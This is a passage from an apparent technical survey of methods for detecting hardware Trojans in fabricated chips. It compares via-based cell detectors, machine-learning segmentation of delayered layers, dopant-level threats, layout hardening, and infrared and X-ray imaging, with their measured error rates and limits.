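The researchers illustrate this with OR2-D0 and OR2-D1, two versions of a gate whose output is 1 when either of its two inputs is 1. Together the two cells have 16 vias, and 12 of them line up. Two of the remaining four exist only in OR2-D1. The other two, one in each cell, are too far apart to match. The score is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. Swapping these cells would not change the logic, since both compute OR, but the score is calculated the same way for cells with different functions.

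The detector compares each cell with the representative of the type named in the layout and with those of other types of similar size. It raises an alarm only if one of the others fits considerably better, so a low score alone is not enough. Suppose that types P and Q have eight vias each and share six positions. A clean P cell scores 1 against P and 12/16, or 0.75, against Q. If a speck of dust adds a ninth bright spot that matches nothing, the scores fall to 16/17 and 12/17, or 0.94 and 0.71. P still fits much better, so the detector raises no alarm, whereas a rule that flagged every score below 0.95 would have raised a false one. If the foundry has put a Q where the layout names a P, the cell scores 0.75 against P and 1 against Q, and the detector flags it.

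On the six replaced cells of each chip, the two detectors compare like this:

| Process | Found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false positives | Found by via position | False positives by via position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

At 28 nanometres, Dorschel and colleagues found the three cells that the earlier inspection had missed, with about a quarter as many false positives. At 65 nanometres, the detector mistook bright artifacts in the images for vias, and there were more than 5,000 false alarms, which would take a reviewer two working weeks to check at a minute each. Persistence analysis did not fix this. The paper lists 40 nanometres among the improvements, but its table shows false positives rising slightly, from 11 to 16.

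The researchers suggest treating the detectors as complementary. For every chip, at least one of them found all six replacements with fewer than 100 false positives. An inspector wouldn't know in advance which detector suits a chip, but 5,000 alarms from one are a fairly clear sign to try the other. Inspectors can also rank the cells by how narrowly the named type beats the best alternative, then review as many as they have time for, starting with the closest calls.

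This is weaker evidence than the original blind test because, by 2026, the dataset and the earlier results were public and the researchers knew which kind of change they were looking for. A detector that works on 24 known replacements may do worse on a new chip, so another blind test would be more useful than further tuning on these four.

The reanalysis also helps explain why the 28-nanometre chip was so difficult. Poor images were part of the problem, but the cells themselves also look more alike than those on the other chips. The researchers measured this using the representatives, which average away most of the noise. Across all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, the mean similarity score was 0.5 at 28 nanometres, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the other processes. A better microscope would therefore solve only part of the problem, and it would not help this method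 distinguish a few pairs with identical via patterns.

### Following the wires from the front

To catch a swapped or added wire, inspectors have to delayer the chip from the front. They can dissolve a layer with liquid chemicals, polish it away, or bombard it with ions or plasma, and many laboratories combine these methods. The surface must stay flat to within a fraction of a layer's thickness, or polishing will expose the next layer in one corner while the previous layer still covers another corner. The operator also has to stop at the right moment. Mistakes can't be undone, and Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

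The images are also harder to use. As in a back-side inspection, the operator photographs each layer in tiles and a program stitches them together. The program then has to stack the layers so that each via meets the wires above and below it, warping the images to fit because layers can be slightly stretched or tilted relative to one another. According to *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), preparation and imaging take weeks to months, and the images take up hundreds of gigabytes.

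The next step is segmentation, which means deciding whether each pixel shows metal or the insulation between wires. Engineers once did this by hand, using printed images spread across the floor. Programs now do most of it, but a program tuned to one chip often fails on another because materials, wire shapes and microscope settings differ. Gehrmann and colleagues tried to solve this by adapting Segment Anything Model 2, a general image-segmentation model from Meta. They used images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structure sizes from 20 to about 200 nanometres.

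The researchers count electrical errors, which are wires that the program has wrongly broken, joined, added or missed, and divide the total by the number of wires. Counting correct pixels would be misleading, because a gap of a few pixels can disconnect a wire. When the researchers retrained only one part of the model, it classified 94.8% of pixels correctly but made 12.1 electrical errors per 100 wires. Retraining a different part raised pixel accuracy only to 97.2% but reduced electrical errors to 0.8 per 100 wires. They also trained the model with a penalty for breaking or merging wires.

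After training on seven chips, the model made 0.72 errors per 100 wires on new images of the same chips, compared with 4.44 for the best earlier method that the researchers could reproduce. On seven chips that weren't in its training data, it made 5.53 errors per 100 wires, compared with 22.25 for the best earlier method. After training on all 14 chips, it made 0.62 errors per 100 wires on new images of them. The result for chips outside the training data comes from only 66 images, so it could change with a larger sample.

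These rates are impressive for an automatic method but still too high for an inspection without human review. On a layer with 100,000 wires, 0.62% means 620 errors, and 5.53% means 5,530. Each error could look like a cut or an added connection when the program compares the result with the layout, and a person would have to check the microscope image to see whether the difference is real. A chip also has several metal layers, each of which would add errors. Karadağ and colleagues consider manual correction unavoidable in practice.

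A golden layout reduces this labour considerably, because the inspector only needs to examine places where the images and layout disagree. The layout can also help train the segmentation program, because researchers can generate artificial microscope images from a GDSII file and know the correct label for every pixel.

Open designs could also speed up this research. Gehrmann and colleagues released their models but, for legal reasons, not their images. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the key results of the 30 papers in their survey that had published tools or data, and succeeded with seven. They propose that researchers photograph chips whose design and PDK are both open, because only then can they legally publish the images with the correct answers.

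*SAMSEM* covers one step of the inspection, and its error rates do not measure how many malicious wiring changes an inspector would find. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* (2022) describes work on a complete process for chips at 40 nanometres and below. The researchers tried it on a design with experimental Trojans. A blind test for wiring on the same scale as the one for cells would be very valuable.

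### Newer manufacturing processes

In the literature that Karadağ and colleagues surveyed, most work on extracting circuits from chips deals with old processes, between 180 and 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover chips at 22 nanometres or below, where the transistors have raised fins. None covers gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced factories began producing around 2022.

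This is a smaller problem for security chips than for processors. The open PDKs are for 130 and 180 nanometres, well within the range researchers have studied, and the larger shapes should be easier to photograph than those in the blind test. An advanced AI processor has tiny structures spread over a large area, and no published work shows that anyone could inspect a whole one.

The equipment for preparing and imaging chips can cost millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues find that it is used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain assurance. Some of these users can probably do more than the published research shows, but an outsider can't rely on abilities that nobody has demonstrated in public.

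### What a clean result covers

If inspectors photograph a chip from the back, review every alarm and find no changes, they can report that each visible logic cell on that die looks like the type named in the layout, and that they found no logic in the places reserved for filler. They should also report how often their method has missed planted changes in a comparable process, and list any cells that dirt concealed.

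The report would not cover the wiring. It might not cover the whole chip either, because the blind test examined only the areas filled with standard cells. A security chip also has memories, which may hold its keys, and often analog circuits, such as those that produce random numbers. Inspectors would have to compare these with the layout separately. A complete front-side inspection could include the wiring, memories and analog circuits, but it would cost much more, and researchers have measured its error rates less thoroughly.

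Even the best result from a destroyed chip is evidence about the chips still in use only if they were made with the same masks and process as that chip, and if the inspectors, not the manufacturer, chose which chip to destroy.

The images outlast the chip, however. Dorschel and colleagues found the three missed replacements by running a better detector on the published files, without needing new chips. If inspectors archive their images, anyone with the layout can repeat the analysis with different software, including people who don't trust the inspectors' program. They still have to trust that the images are unedited and show the chip in question.

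## Which changes would imaging miss, and can design expose them?

Better software can find an altered cell in old images only if the alteration is visible in them. Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging* that any change in what a circuit does must come from a change in its physical structure, so every functional change is visible in principle. In practice, a microscope records only some features of some layers, and changes to anything else don't appear in the images.

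### Cells that look alike

Images from the back of a chip show little besides the vias and the trenches of insulation between transistors. Dorschel and colleagues used their via score to compare all cell types that have the same width but different functions. In three of the four libraries, they found pairs whose vias all coincide. The 65-nanometre library had no such pair, but about 97% of the vias match in its closest pair.

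Most of these pairs are a gate and its inverse. Four of the five pairs at 28 nanometres are an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth, like the pair at 90 nanometres, is XOR and XNOR, which gives 1 when its inputs agree. The pair at 40 nanometres is a cell that supplies a constant 1 and a cell that supplies a constant 0.

Dorschel and colleagues measured the cases a careful attacker would choose. They took the ten most similar pairs of cells in each library and tested every copy of both cells against both standard patterns. The cell counts below add up their figures for the cell types in the identical pairs.

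| Process | Pairs with identical vias | Cells of these types on the chip | Result for the ten most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | 8,298 of 453,850 | identical pair indistinguishable, almost no misses for the other nine |
| 65 nm | 0 | none | about half of swaps missed for two pairs, about 20% or fewer for eight |
| 40 nm | 1 | 31 of 917,819 | identical pair indistinguishable, mostly better results for the others |
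| 28 nm | 5 | 9,631 of 1,467,851 | most swaps missed for the five identical pairs, far fewer for the others |

The affected cells are a small part of each chip, but an attacker may need very few of them. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor in Ibex that needed two substitutions at 28 nanometres and three at 65, though only as a layout, not in a manufactured chip. If inspectors always miss a look-alike, they will miss it however many times it is used.

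Sharper images would not help a detector that relies on vias, because the via patterns are the same. Comparing whole images adds little, because cells with similar vias tend to have similar insulation trenches too. At 90 nanometres, the older method of matching whole images missed almost all swaps within the ten most similar cell pairs. Inspectors could also photograph the lowest metal layer from the front. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to distinguish cells with very different functions, but to show little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nanometres.

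They claim only that the cells are indistinguishable in these images. Imaging that reveals doping could separate some of the pairs, and electrical tests might expose some swaps, but they tried neither. They also predict that the problem will grow as processes shrink. That is plausible, since tighter layouts tend to be more regular, but their evidence comes from a single 28-nanometre library. They cite work by Liu and colleagues that found no identical via patterns in a 55-nanometre library, so the choice of library also matters.

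### Changes in doping

A transistor's behaviour depends on whether its regions have n-type doping, which supplies extra electrons, or p-type doping, which leaves a shortage of them. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes Trojans made only by changing the doping. The extended version (2014) explains that all the wiring layers still match the original design, so neither ordinary microscopy nor comparison with a golden chip would reveal the change. Becker and colleagues applied the idea to a random number generator derived from one in Intel's processors. The altered generator's numbers were much easier to guess, yet it passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests from NIST.

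They thought a dedicated microscope setup might identify the type of doping, but would be impractical for a large chip. A year after the original paper, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an ordinary scanning electron microscope can identify it. They polished a 180-nanometre test chip down to the contacts, the metal plugs that join the transistors to the wiring. A transistor region can be n-type or p-type, and so can the larger area of silicon around it, called the well. The contacts had a different brightness for each of the four combinations.

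Dopant atoms are far too sparse to see, but doping affects how bright a contact looks under the electron beam. At suitable settings, the beam knocks more electrons out of a contact than it delivers, so the contact becomes positively charged unless other electrons flow in from the silicon below. A charged contact pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so fewer reach the detector and the contact looks dark. The doping determines how much conducting silicon lies behind the contact, and therefore how easily new electrons arrive.

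Sugawara and colleagues estimated how many images it would take to inspect an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates. At a magnification of 1,500, 77 images cover the circuit, but only one of the four combinations stands out. Telling all four apart takes four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images, or about 1,230. By the same figures, a square millimetre needs about 3,200 images. At 20 seconds per image, as in the 65-nanometre inspection in the previous section, that takes 18 hours, within the range of 12 to 50 hours per square millimetre for the four chips there.

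This rough estimate suggests that imaging a small security chip made in an old process is feasible, but it leaves out preparation and assumes even contrast across the whole chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniform images of this kind to be extremely costly because they require more microscope time and more sacrificed chips. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) likewise calls detection extremely difficult in practice for large designs in the newest processes. The technique itself is not unusual, however. A 2017 article in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, a magazine of the engineering society ASM International, recommends low beam voltages for telling n-type from p-type regions at the contacts when extracting a circuit.

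A reversal of dopant type is also relatively easy to detect. A foundry could instead alter the dopant concentration, for example to make a chip age faster, or dope only part of a region, which weakens the transistor. Sugawara and colleagues' test chip contained only the four clear-cut combinations. Measuring concentration is much harder, and *Multi-Length-Scale Dopants Analysis of an Image Sensor* (2025) concludes that no single technique can measure the trace concentrations in advanced devices. One ion-beam method maps large areas at a resolution below 20 nanometres, but the maps are largely qualitative unless the laboratory has reference samples, which inspectors would not want to get from the foundry they suspect. Atom probe tomography combines fine resolution with high sensitivity, but it examines a volume at most 100 nanometres wide and 500 deep, so it could only spot-check individual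 transistors.

### Unimaged layers and very small additions

Back-side images do not show the wiring. According to Becker and colleagues, inspectors who photograph every layer can usually detect added wires and transistors very reliably.

Added circuits are easier to catch than pure rewiring because they leave evidence in both the cells and the wiring. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) observe in *T-TER* that every documented Trojan that an attacker can control has a wire running to, or directly beside, a security-critical wire. An inspector who can't see that wire may still see the added cells, which are absent when someone has only rerouted existing wires.

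The smallest addition that Trippel and colleagues consider is an analogue Trojan called A2, made of a capacitor and a logic gate. It takes up 20 placement sites, the narrow slots into which a layout's rows are divided. A purely digital version needs 91 cells and 1,444 sites. A2's effect on power consumption and other electrical measurements is well below the noise, but its small size is less of an obstacle to inspection under a microscope. Inspectors in the blind test found all 16 added cells, each standing alone. Those were ordinary logic cells, though, so the result may not apply to a capacitor.

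### Designing without look-alikes

Designers can remove the look-alike problem by not using the cells that cause it. The five identical pairs at 28 nanometres involve nine cell types, since one buffer belongs to two pairs. Dorschel and colleagues set their design tools to avoid all nine types, in eight variants each, and laid out the Ibex processor again. The new layout increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%, and worsened timing by 0.047%.

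Designers have to ban both cells of each pair. If they banned only XNOR, the foundry could still replace any XOR in the layout with the look-alike XNOR from its own library. With both banned, the foundry can still put an XNOR into the chip, but it will look different from the cell at that position in the layout.

These overheads are very low, but they come from one small processor running at only 50 megahertz. A design with tighter timing might have larger ones. In the next five pairs at 28 nanometres, about 99% of the vias match, and a cautious designer might want to ban some of those too. The comparison takes little work, since designers who have the PDK need to make it only once for each library and don't have to photograph a chip. If the PDK is open, outsiders can check the list of banned cells.

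Dorschel and colleagues would prefer foundries' rules for library design to require a minimum visible difference between cell types. At the very least, no two types should share a via pattern. A larger required difference would let inspectors use cheaper, less precise images, but would give library designers less freedom.

Cells could also carry markers for optical microscopes, and Dorschel and colleagues cite two such proposals. Zaraee and colleagues suggested tiny metal structures that identify each cell type in near-infrared light, and Zhou and colleagues suggested optical features in filler cells to improve contrast. Infrared light passes through silicon, but it blurs anything much smaller than a micrometre. Cells are about that size, so a microscope could measure the brightness of each cell even though it can't resolve the wires inside.

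Adato and colleagues investigated whether cells already have such a signature without added markers. The metal wires in each type of cell reflect some wavelengths and polarizations of light more strongly than others. In simulations with a 45-nanometre library, five measurements per cell identified six types of gate with nearly 90% accuracy. They estimate that scanning a square centimetre would take two to three minutes. However, an error rate of 10% means 100,000 wrong identifications on a chip with a million cells, and real libraries have hundreds of cell types. These signatures are too weak to verify a chip, which is a reason to add stronger ones.

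Banned cells, distinguishable libraries and markers all work best against someone who can only swap one library cell for another, because the substituted cell keeps its own appearance. A foundry that draws its own cells could make one cell look like another.

### Leaving no room for additions

Added cells need space. Trippel and colleagues say layouts are usually 60–80% dense because the wires need room, and cite earlier work that found 95% to be the practical maximum. Filling that space with ordinary filler cells doesn't help much. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *TroLLoc* that a foundry can remove most of them without disturbing the circuit, and that even a very dense layout will have 20 free sites somewhere, which is enough for A2.

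A newer approach is to break up the gaps. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches a layout for gaps of at least 20 adjoining free sites. It moves the cells at each gap's corners one site sideways, towards the middle. If several rounds bring no improvement, it moves them up or down a row instead. It continues until no gap of that size remains. The researchers report negligible effects on power, speed and area for 12 test circuits. But the free sites remain in smaller groups, and an attacker who can also move cells might gather them again.

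*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues) describes a contest in which four teams with 23 designers hardened the layouts of six cryptographic circuits against Trojans, using an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Three attackers then tried to fit 36 Trojans into those layouts. The contest banned filler cells and required the defenders' layouts to meet every timing and manufacturing rule. It did not cover changes in doping.

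The defenders filled up to 94.6% of the sites while mostly preserving design quality. On one of the hardest circuits, only the winning team eliminated every gap of 20 or more sites, but the attackers still fitted a Trojan into that layout without breaking any manufacturing rules. No team eliminated all the free sites on any circuit.

The attackers tried 108 combinations of a Trojan and a hardened layout from the three best teams. The methods used in the contest produced one result that broke no manufacturing rules, and improved methods later produced 18, half of them in the winning team's layouts. The other 90 had an average of between 7 and 35 violations, depending on the team. The attackers would have had to repair those by hand, or the altered chip would probably have been impossible to make. Hardening clearly makes an attack more laborious, but attacks still succeeded in one of every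 six combinations, which is too often for a defence that has to work alone.

A hardened layout may help an inspector more than these figures suggest. Knechtel and colleagues scored whether an altered layout could be manufactured, not whether anyone would notice the alteration. The most aggressive attacks made room by rearranging existing cells, and each moved cell no longer matches its position in the golden layout. A small addition to a dense layout could therefore visibly displace many cells. Nobody has measured this effect, and the next contest would be a good place to do so.

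Wang and colleagues combine dense layouts with logic locking, which adds gates that work correctly only after a trusted party has loaded a secret key into the finished chip. Without the key, the foundry can't fully understand the circuit it is making. The scheme suits an open design badly because it assumes the foundry has no working reference for testing guesses at the key, and published source code provides one.

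### Guarding the important wires

Trippel and colleagues propose T-TER, which protects wires instead of empty space. Designers choose the security-critical wires, such as those that carry key bits, and surround them with guard wires that have no other function. To reach a protected wire, an attacker has to remove the guards, shift them all elsewhere or bend one out of the way. In a simulated 45-nanometre design, the guards covered every exposed surface of the chosen wires, with power and timing overheads below 1%.

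The guards are useful only if someone checks them after manufacture. An electrical continuity test would reveal a missing guard, and interference between neighbouring wires would show whether the guards had moved. A bent guard is harder to detect, because the smallest useful detour adds only 0.28 micrometres to its length. A pulse travels along the wire at the speed of light divided by the square root of the insulator's dielectric constant, which is 3.9 here. The added delay is therefore

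0.28 micrometres × √3.9 ÷ (3 × 10⁸ metres per second) ≈ 1.8 femtoseconds.

The best instruments have an error of about 2.6 femtoseconds per measurement, so one reading isn't enough. Trippel and colleagues calculate that at most 14 readings would give 95% confidence. They have not tried this on a manufactured chip, and the method requires access to the ends of the guard wires. It also becomes less attractive as the share of critical wires grows, which may be a problem for a chip whose whole purpose is security.

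No single remedy covers all four kinds of change:

| Change | No look-alike cells | Dense layout | Guard wires | Imaging that shows doping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library cell replaced by a look-alike | exposes it in back-side images | no help | no help | may expose some, untested |
| Doping altered inside a cell | no help | no help | no help | exposes reversed types, shown at 180 nm |
| Existing wires rerouted | no help | leaves less room | protects only the guarded wires | no help |
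| Small circuit added | no help | makes it harder | protects only the guarded wires | little help |

Doping changes are the only ones in the table that design can't help expose, so inspectors have to rely on the microscope or on electrical tests. To find rerouted wires, they still need images of the metal layers.

The design remedies also must be in place before the foundry makes the masks. For a chip already in production, an inspector with the layout and the cell drawings can at least count the cells that have a twin in the library and list them as unverified.

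## Can a chip be imaged without destroying it?

Delayering gives inspectors a detailed picture of a chip but destroys it. To check the chip that will hold the keys, they need radiation that passes through silicon and leaves the circuit working. Infrared light does this with equipment cheap enough for individual users, but it shows little that is smaller than a micrometre. X-rays can resolve single transistors, but researchers have so far scanned only tiny regions at that resolution, and they usually had to thin the chip or cut a piece out of it first.

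### Seeing through the back of a chip

Silicon absorbs photons that have enough energy to free one of its electrons, about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. A photon of green light, at 550 nanometres, has 2.3 electronvolts, and green light gets only a few micrometres into a chip. At 1,100 nanometres the energy falls to 1.1 electronvolts, and light of longer wavelengths passes through. Huang puts the transition between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, beyond which silicon is as transparent as glass.

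Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they lose sensitivity over the same range of wavelengths in which the chip becomes transparent. Huang's method, Infra-Red, In-Situ inspection (IRIS), uses the narrow band where the chip lets some light through and the sensor can still detect it. At 1,000 nanometres, a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about 100 times weaker than in ordinary photography, but a stronger lamp and an exposure of several seconds compensate. The user also has to remove the filter that blocks infrared light in consumer cameras.

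An infrared camera can image the chip while it is still on its circuit board. In many modern packages, the chip lies face down on solder balls with its back exposed. Infrared light enters through the back, reflects off the metal closest to the transistors and returns to the camera. Even on a loose chip, the back gives a better view, because a grid of power lines often covers the circuitry on the front.

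A lens can't separate two points that are closer together than about

wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture),

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With light of 1,070 nanometres and an aperture of 0.5, the limit is 1,070 nanometres, or about a micrometre. No lens working in air can have an aperture above 1, so even a perfect one would stop at about half a micrometre. Light has a shorter wavelength inside silicon, and a silicon lens pressed against the chip could in theory reach about 150 nanometres. A reader suggested such a lens in the comments on bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. Huang liked the idea, but he wants to keep the equipment cheap so that people actually use it.

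Non-destructive imaging is cheap. *IRIS*, a talk by bunnie Huang, prices a manually adjusted microscope at under 300 euros and a fully automatic one at about 5,000. The automatic machine focuses each image in less than 10 seconds, and joining about 200 images takes 10 to 15 minutes, with some cleanup by hand. Huang expects a few owners of automatic machines to publish reference images that other users can compare with their own chips. These images have the same weakness as any golden chip. Users of an open design can avoid it by comparing their chip with the layout instead.

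The manufacturer has to package the chip so that it can be inspected. Plastic, paint or film on the back of the chip blocks the view. Heavily doped silicon, which Huang suspects Intel and the Chinese foundry SMIC use, scatters too much light. The most advanced processors increasingly carry power wiring on their backs, and infrared light can't get through metal. A rough surface blurs the picture, so the manufacturer should order a mirror polish, which is neither difficult nor unusual.

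### What a micrometre of resolution reveals

Huang's automatic machine has photographed an entire chip made in SkyWater's open 130-nanometre process. Each dot in the image is a logic gate, a filler cell or a flip-flop, which stores one bit. Coloured rectangles drawn from the design files line up with the dots. Huang concludes on bunniestudios that IRIS has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on such a chip, though this remains uncertain because the counting software was unfinished.

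In an image of a 22-nanometre chip, a gate may be only a few pixels across, but Huang estimates that an inspector could still rule out added logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops. The manufacturer had ground the back of this chip without polishing it, so a polished chip should allow a tighter limit. The method still needs a blind test like the one done with electron microscope images, because neither estimate comes from one.

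bunnie describes three hypothetical Trojans that show where the method stops working. The first sits in a network chip and records a few kilobytes of traffic. It needs a memory block and perhaps a small processor core, which are easy to spot in a 65-nanometre chip.

The second changes a processor so that one unusual form of its load instruction ignores memory protection. This takes 10 to 100 extra cells, and Huang considers it "probably detectable". If the attacker adds the logic to the source and runs the design tools again, many neighbouring cells move. An attacker with full control of the layout could hold those cells in place, but this would somewhat worsen timing or power use.

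The third Trojan weakens an encryption circuit. AES-256 scrambles data in 14 rounds, and a compact chip reuses one circuit for all of them. By changing a few connections, perhaps only some vias, an attacker could make the result depend on just two rounds. The chip still runs all 14, so its timing and power consumption look normal, and it can still decrypt whatever it has encrypted. If the key never leaves the chip, nobody can compare the output with that of a correct implementation. The attack adds no cells, so the infrared image doesn't change.

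The same limits apply to imaging the circuit for F from the earlier sections. At 130 nanometres, IRIS can show that a cell of roughly the right kind is in the position shown in the layout, but not whether someone has swapped wires B and C in the layers above or changed the doping inside the cell. An attacker could also connect spare gates, which designers often leave in a chip for late repairs, without changing the gate count.

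An IRIS match is still evidence about the actual chip in use, and the owner can obtain it at home just before switching the device on. It shows that the chip has the right large blocks in the right places, and it limits how much logic anyone could have added. Huang relies on electrical tests through the scan chains to check the wiring.

### Looking for hidden memory

A secure computer can erase or overwrite all its memory at startup so that no foreign code survives. This doesn't work if the chip has memory that its published design leaves out. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) explains that an attacker could easily hide such memory. A few extra kilobytes would not enlarge a chip like the Baochip-1x, and their power consumption would be too small to distinguish from normal differences between chips. The memory could also stay disconnected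 until a program writes a secret sequence of words to one register, so a search through every address would not find it.

An extra memory block would be easy to see in an infrared image because even the smallest block is far larger than a micrometre. Inspectors only have to count the blocks and compare the total with the number in the source code. The totals match on the Baochip-1x.

A more careful attacker might enlarge a block that is already there. One of the Baochip-1x's cache memories holds 1,024 words of 32 bits each. Address decoders run down the middle, with four dark areas of storage cells on either side. Along the bottom edge, each side has 16 column circuits, which read and write the bits, and these are far enough apart to count. The storage cells themselves are too small to see, but the published size of the memory leaves only one arrangement that fits. Each column circuit serves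 four columns of cells, and each dark area has 64 rows:

64 rows × 4 columns × 16 column circuits × 8 areas = 32,768 bits = 1,024 words × 32 bits.

Making the words longer would require more column circuits, which inspectors would notice. An extra row would be harder to spot. Across both sides, it would hold four 32-bit words, or 128 bits, just enough for a copy of a common type of encryption key. If the attacker used ordinary design tools, the row would probably still be detectable, because 1,024 words already use every combination of 10 address bits. A block with 1,028 words would need an eleventh address bit and noticeably larger decoders.

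Someone inside the foundry could instead draw a custom row by hand. Huang calls detecting such a row a coin toss, but he also expects detection to succeed in older processes and probably at 22 nanometres. Overall, he concludes that inspection rules out kilobytes of hidden memory but might miss a few dozen bytes. The claim about kilobytes is very solid, given the size of a memory block, but the claim about a few dozen bytes is one expert's judgement, since nobody has planted extra rows in a chip to see whether inspectors find them. The attacker would also have to hide the logic that uses those bytes.

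The images for this analysis came from Hamamatsu's iPhemos-MP, a microscope that sweeps an infrared laser across the chip. Huang's original paper on IRIS put the price of a related model at roughly a million dollars, about 200 times that of his automatic machine. The laser's 1,300-nanometre wavelength is longer than that of his lamps, but better optics give the microscope a higher resolution. According to bunniestudios, a home-made IRIS microscope resolves many of the same details with less clarity and contrast. The cheapest IRIS version is enough for counting memory blocks, but an inspector looking for an extra row would probably do better to borrow a laser microscope.

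### How X-rays form an image without a lens

An ordinary X-ray of a packaged chip shows the outline of the die and the wires connecting it to the package, but hardly any of the circuit. Seeing the circuit's wiring takes far higher resolution, more than X-ray lenses can provide. Microscopes with such lenses had imaged circuits at a resolution of about 30 to 40 nanometres, according to Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching*.

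Ptychography forms an image by computation instead of with a lens. The instrument sends a narrow beam of coherent X-rays, whose waves are in step, through one spot on the chip. Copper shifts the waves by a different amount than silicon does, so the waves interfere behind the chip and form a pattern on a detector. The detector records the pattern's brightness but not the shifts, and many different circuits could produce the same brightness. The instrument therefore records many patterns, moving the chip by less than the beam's width each time so that the spots overlap. Every part of the circuit then affects several patterns, and an algorithm searches for a single image consistent with all of them. The resolution depends on the widest angle at which the detector still picks up a strong signal, rather than on a lens.

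Deng and colleagues showed that this works through the full thickness of a chip. They took a 65-nanometre chip with eight copper layers out of its package and imaged it through 300 micrometres of silicon. Scratches on the back caused stripes in the image, so they polished 60 micrometres off the back and imaged the chip again. They could then clearly see details smaller than 20 nanometres.

That agrees with their calculation of the exposure required. To distinguish 20 nanometres of copper from silicon inside a chip of this thickness, the detector needs about 840,000 photons for each resolved spot. The beam delivered 2,600 photons per square nanometre, so the smallest resolvable spot has a side of

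√(840,000 ÷ 2,600) ≈ 18 nanometres.

The polished chip was still thick enough to handle safely and to carry away heat. But the image shows all eight wiring layers overlapping, so an inspector would find it hard to tell which layer a wire belongs to.

It is also unclear whether a chip still works after such a scan. Deng and colleagues expect that future instruments could image whole chips and leave them able to pass electrical tests. However, X-rays leave electric charge in a transistor's insulating layers, and enough of it stops the transistor from switching properly. Based on the exposure above, the circuit absorbs a dose roughly estimated at more than a million grays (the unit of absorbed radiation), while ordinary commercial chips often fail below a thousand. A "non-destructive" scan may therefore leave a chip physically intact but no longer working. Researchers could test this by scanning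 working chips and checking whether they still work.

To separate the layers, the instrument has to image the chip from many directions. In tomography, the sample turns through 180 degrees while the beam passes through it, and a program combines the views into a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan. A flat chip is hard to scan this way because at some angles the beam would have to travel through millimetres of material. Researchers therefore cut out a tiny pillar that is about equally thick from every side. Laminography tilts the axis of rotation so that a flat chip can turn without being edge-on to the beam. The chip can stay whole, but the image is less sharp vertically than horizontally because some viewing directions are missing.

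### The Swiss scans

The best-known X-ray images of chips come from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator the size of a large building that produces very bright X-rays.

| Scan | Resolution | Region | Scan time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, tomography | 14.6 nm | 10 µm across | about 23 hours for a similar pillar in 2019 | pillar cut from the chip |
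| 2019, laminography | 18.9 nm | 40 µm across | 60 hours | whole die, silicon thinned to 20 µm |
| 2019, overview of the same die | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | as above |
| 2024, tomography | 4 nm | less than 5 µm across | 40 hours | pillar cut from the chip |

*High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* describes the 2017 scan, in which researchers could follow every connection in part of an Intel processor, down to the transistors. But according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*, only the X-ray measurement was non-destructive, since extracting the sample destroyed the chip.

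The institute used laminography to address this problem. In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (2019), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues mounted a complete die measuring 2.5 by 2.5 millimetres, made in a 16-nanometre process. They scanned a larger area coarsely, then zoomed in on a region of their choice. Before imaging, they had polished the die's silicon down to 20 micrometres. Deng and colleagues warn that chips thinned over large areas are fragile and get rid of heat poorly, so this one was probably unfit to go back into a device.

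*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips, Diaz and colleagues, 2024) reports a scan of a commercial chip from a 7-nanometre process, detailed enough to study individual transistors. The team returned to scanning a pillar, this one less than 5 micrometres across and cut from the chip with a focused ion beam. Slight wobbling of the X-ray beam had blurred long exposures, so they took many short exposures at each spot, worked out the beam's position in each, and added together those with the same position, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains.

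In *Chip Scan* (2020), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues went on to compare an X-ray image with a layout. They extracted the wires of the second-lowest metal layer from a small part of the laminography scan and confirmed that the connections matched the GDSII file. Then they replaced a small part of the layout with a false wiring pattern, and their program found the mismatch automatically. A wiring inspection needs this comparison, but theirs covered only one layer of a small area, and they do not report how often the program misses a change or raises a false alarm.

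They also suggest that the same instrument could identify dopants from the X-rays those atoms emit when the beam hits them. Huang, by contrast, lists doping changes among those that ptychography can't detect. The suggestion is worth testing because dopants are hard to detect with nearly every other kind of imaging.

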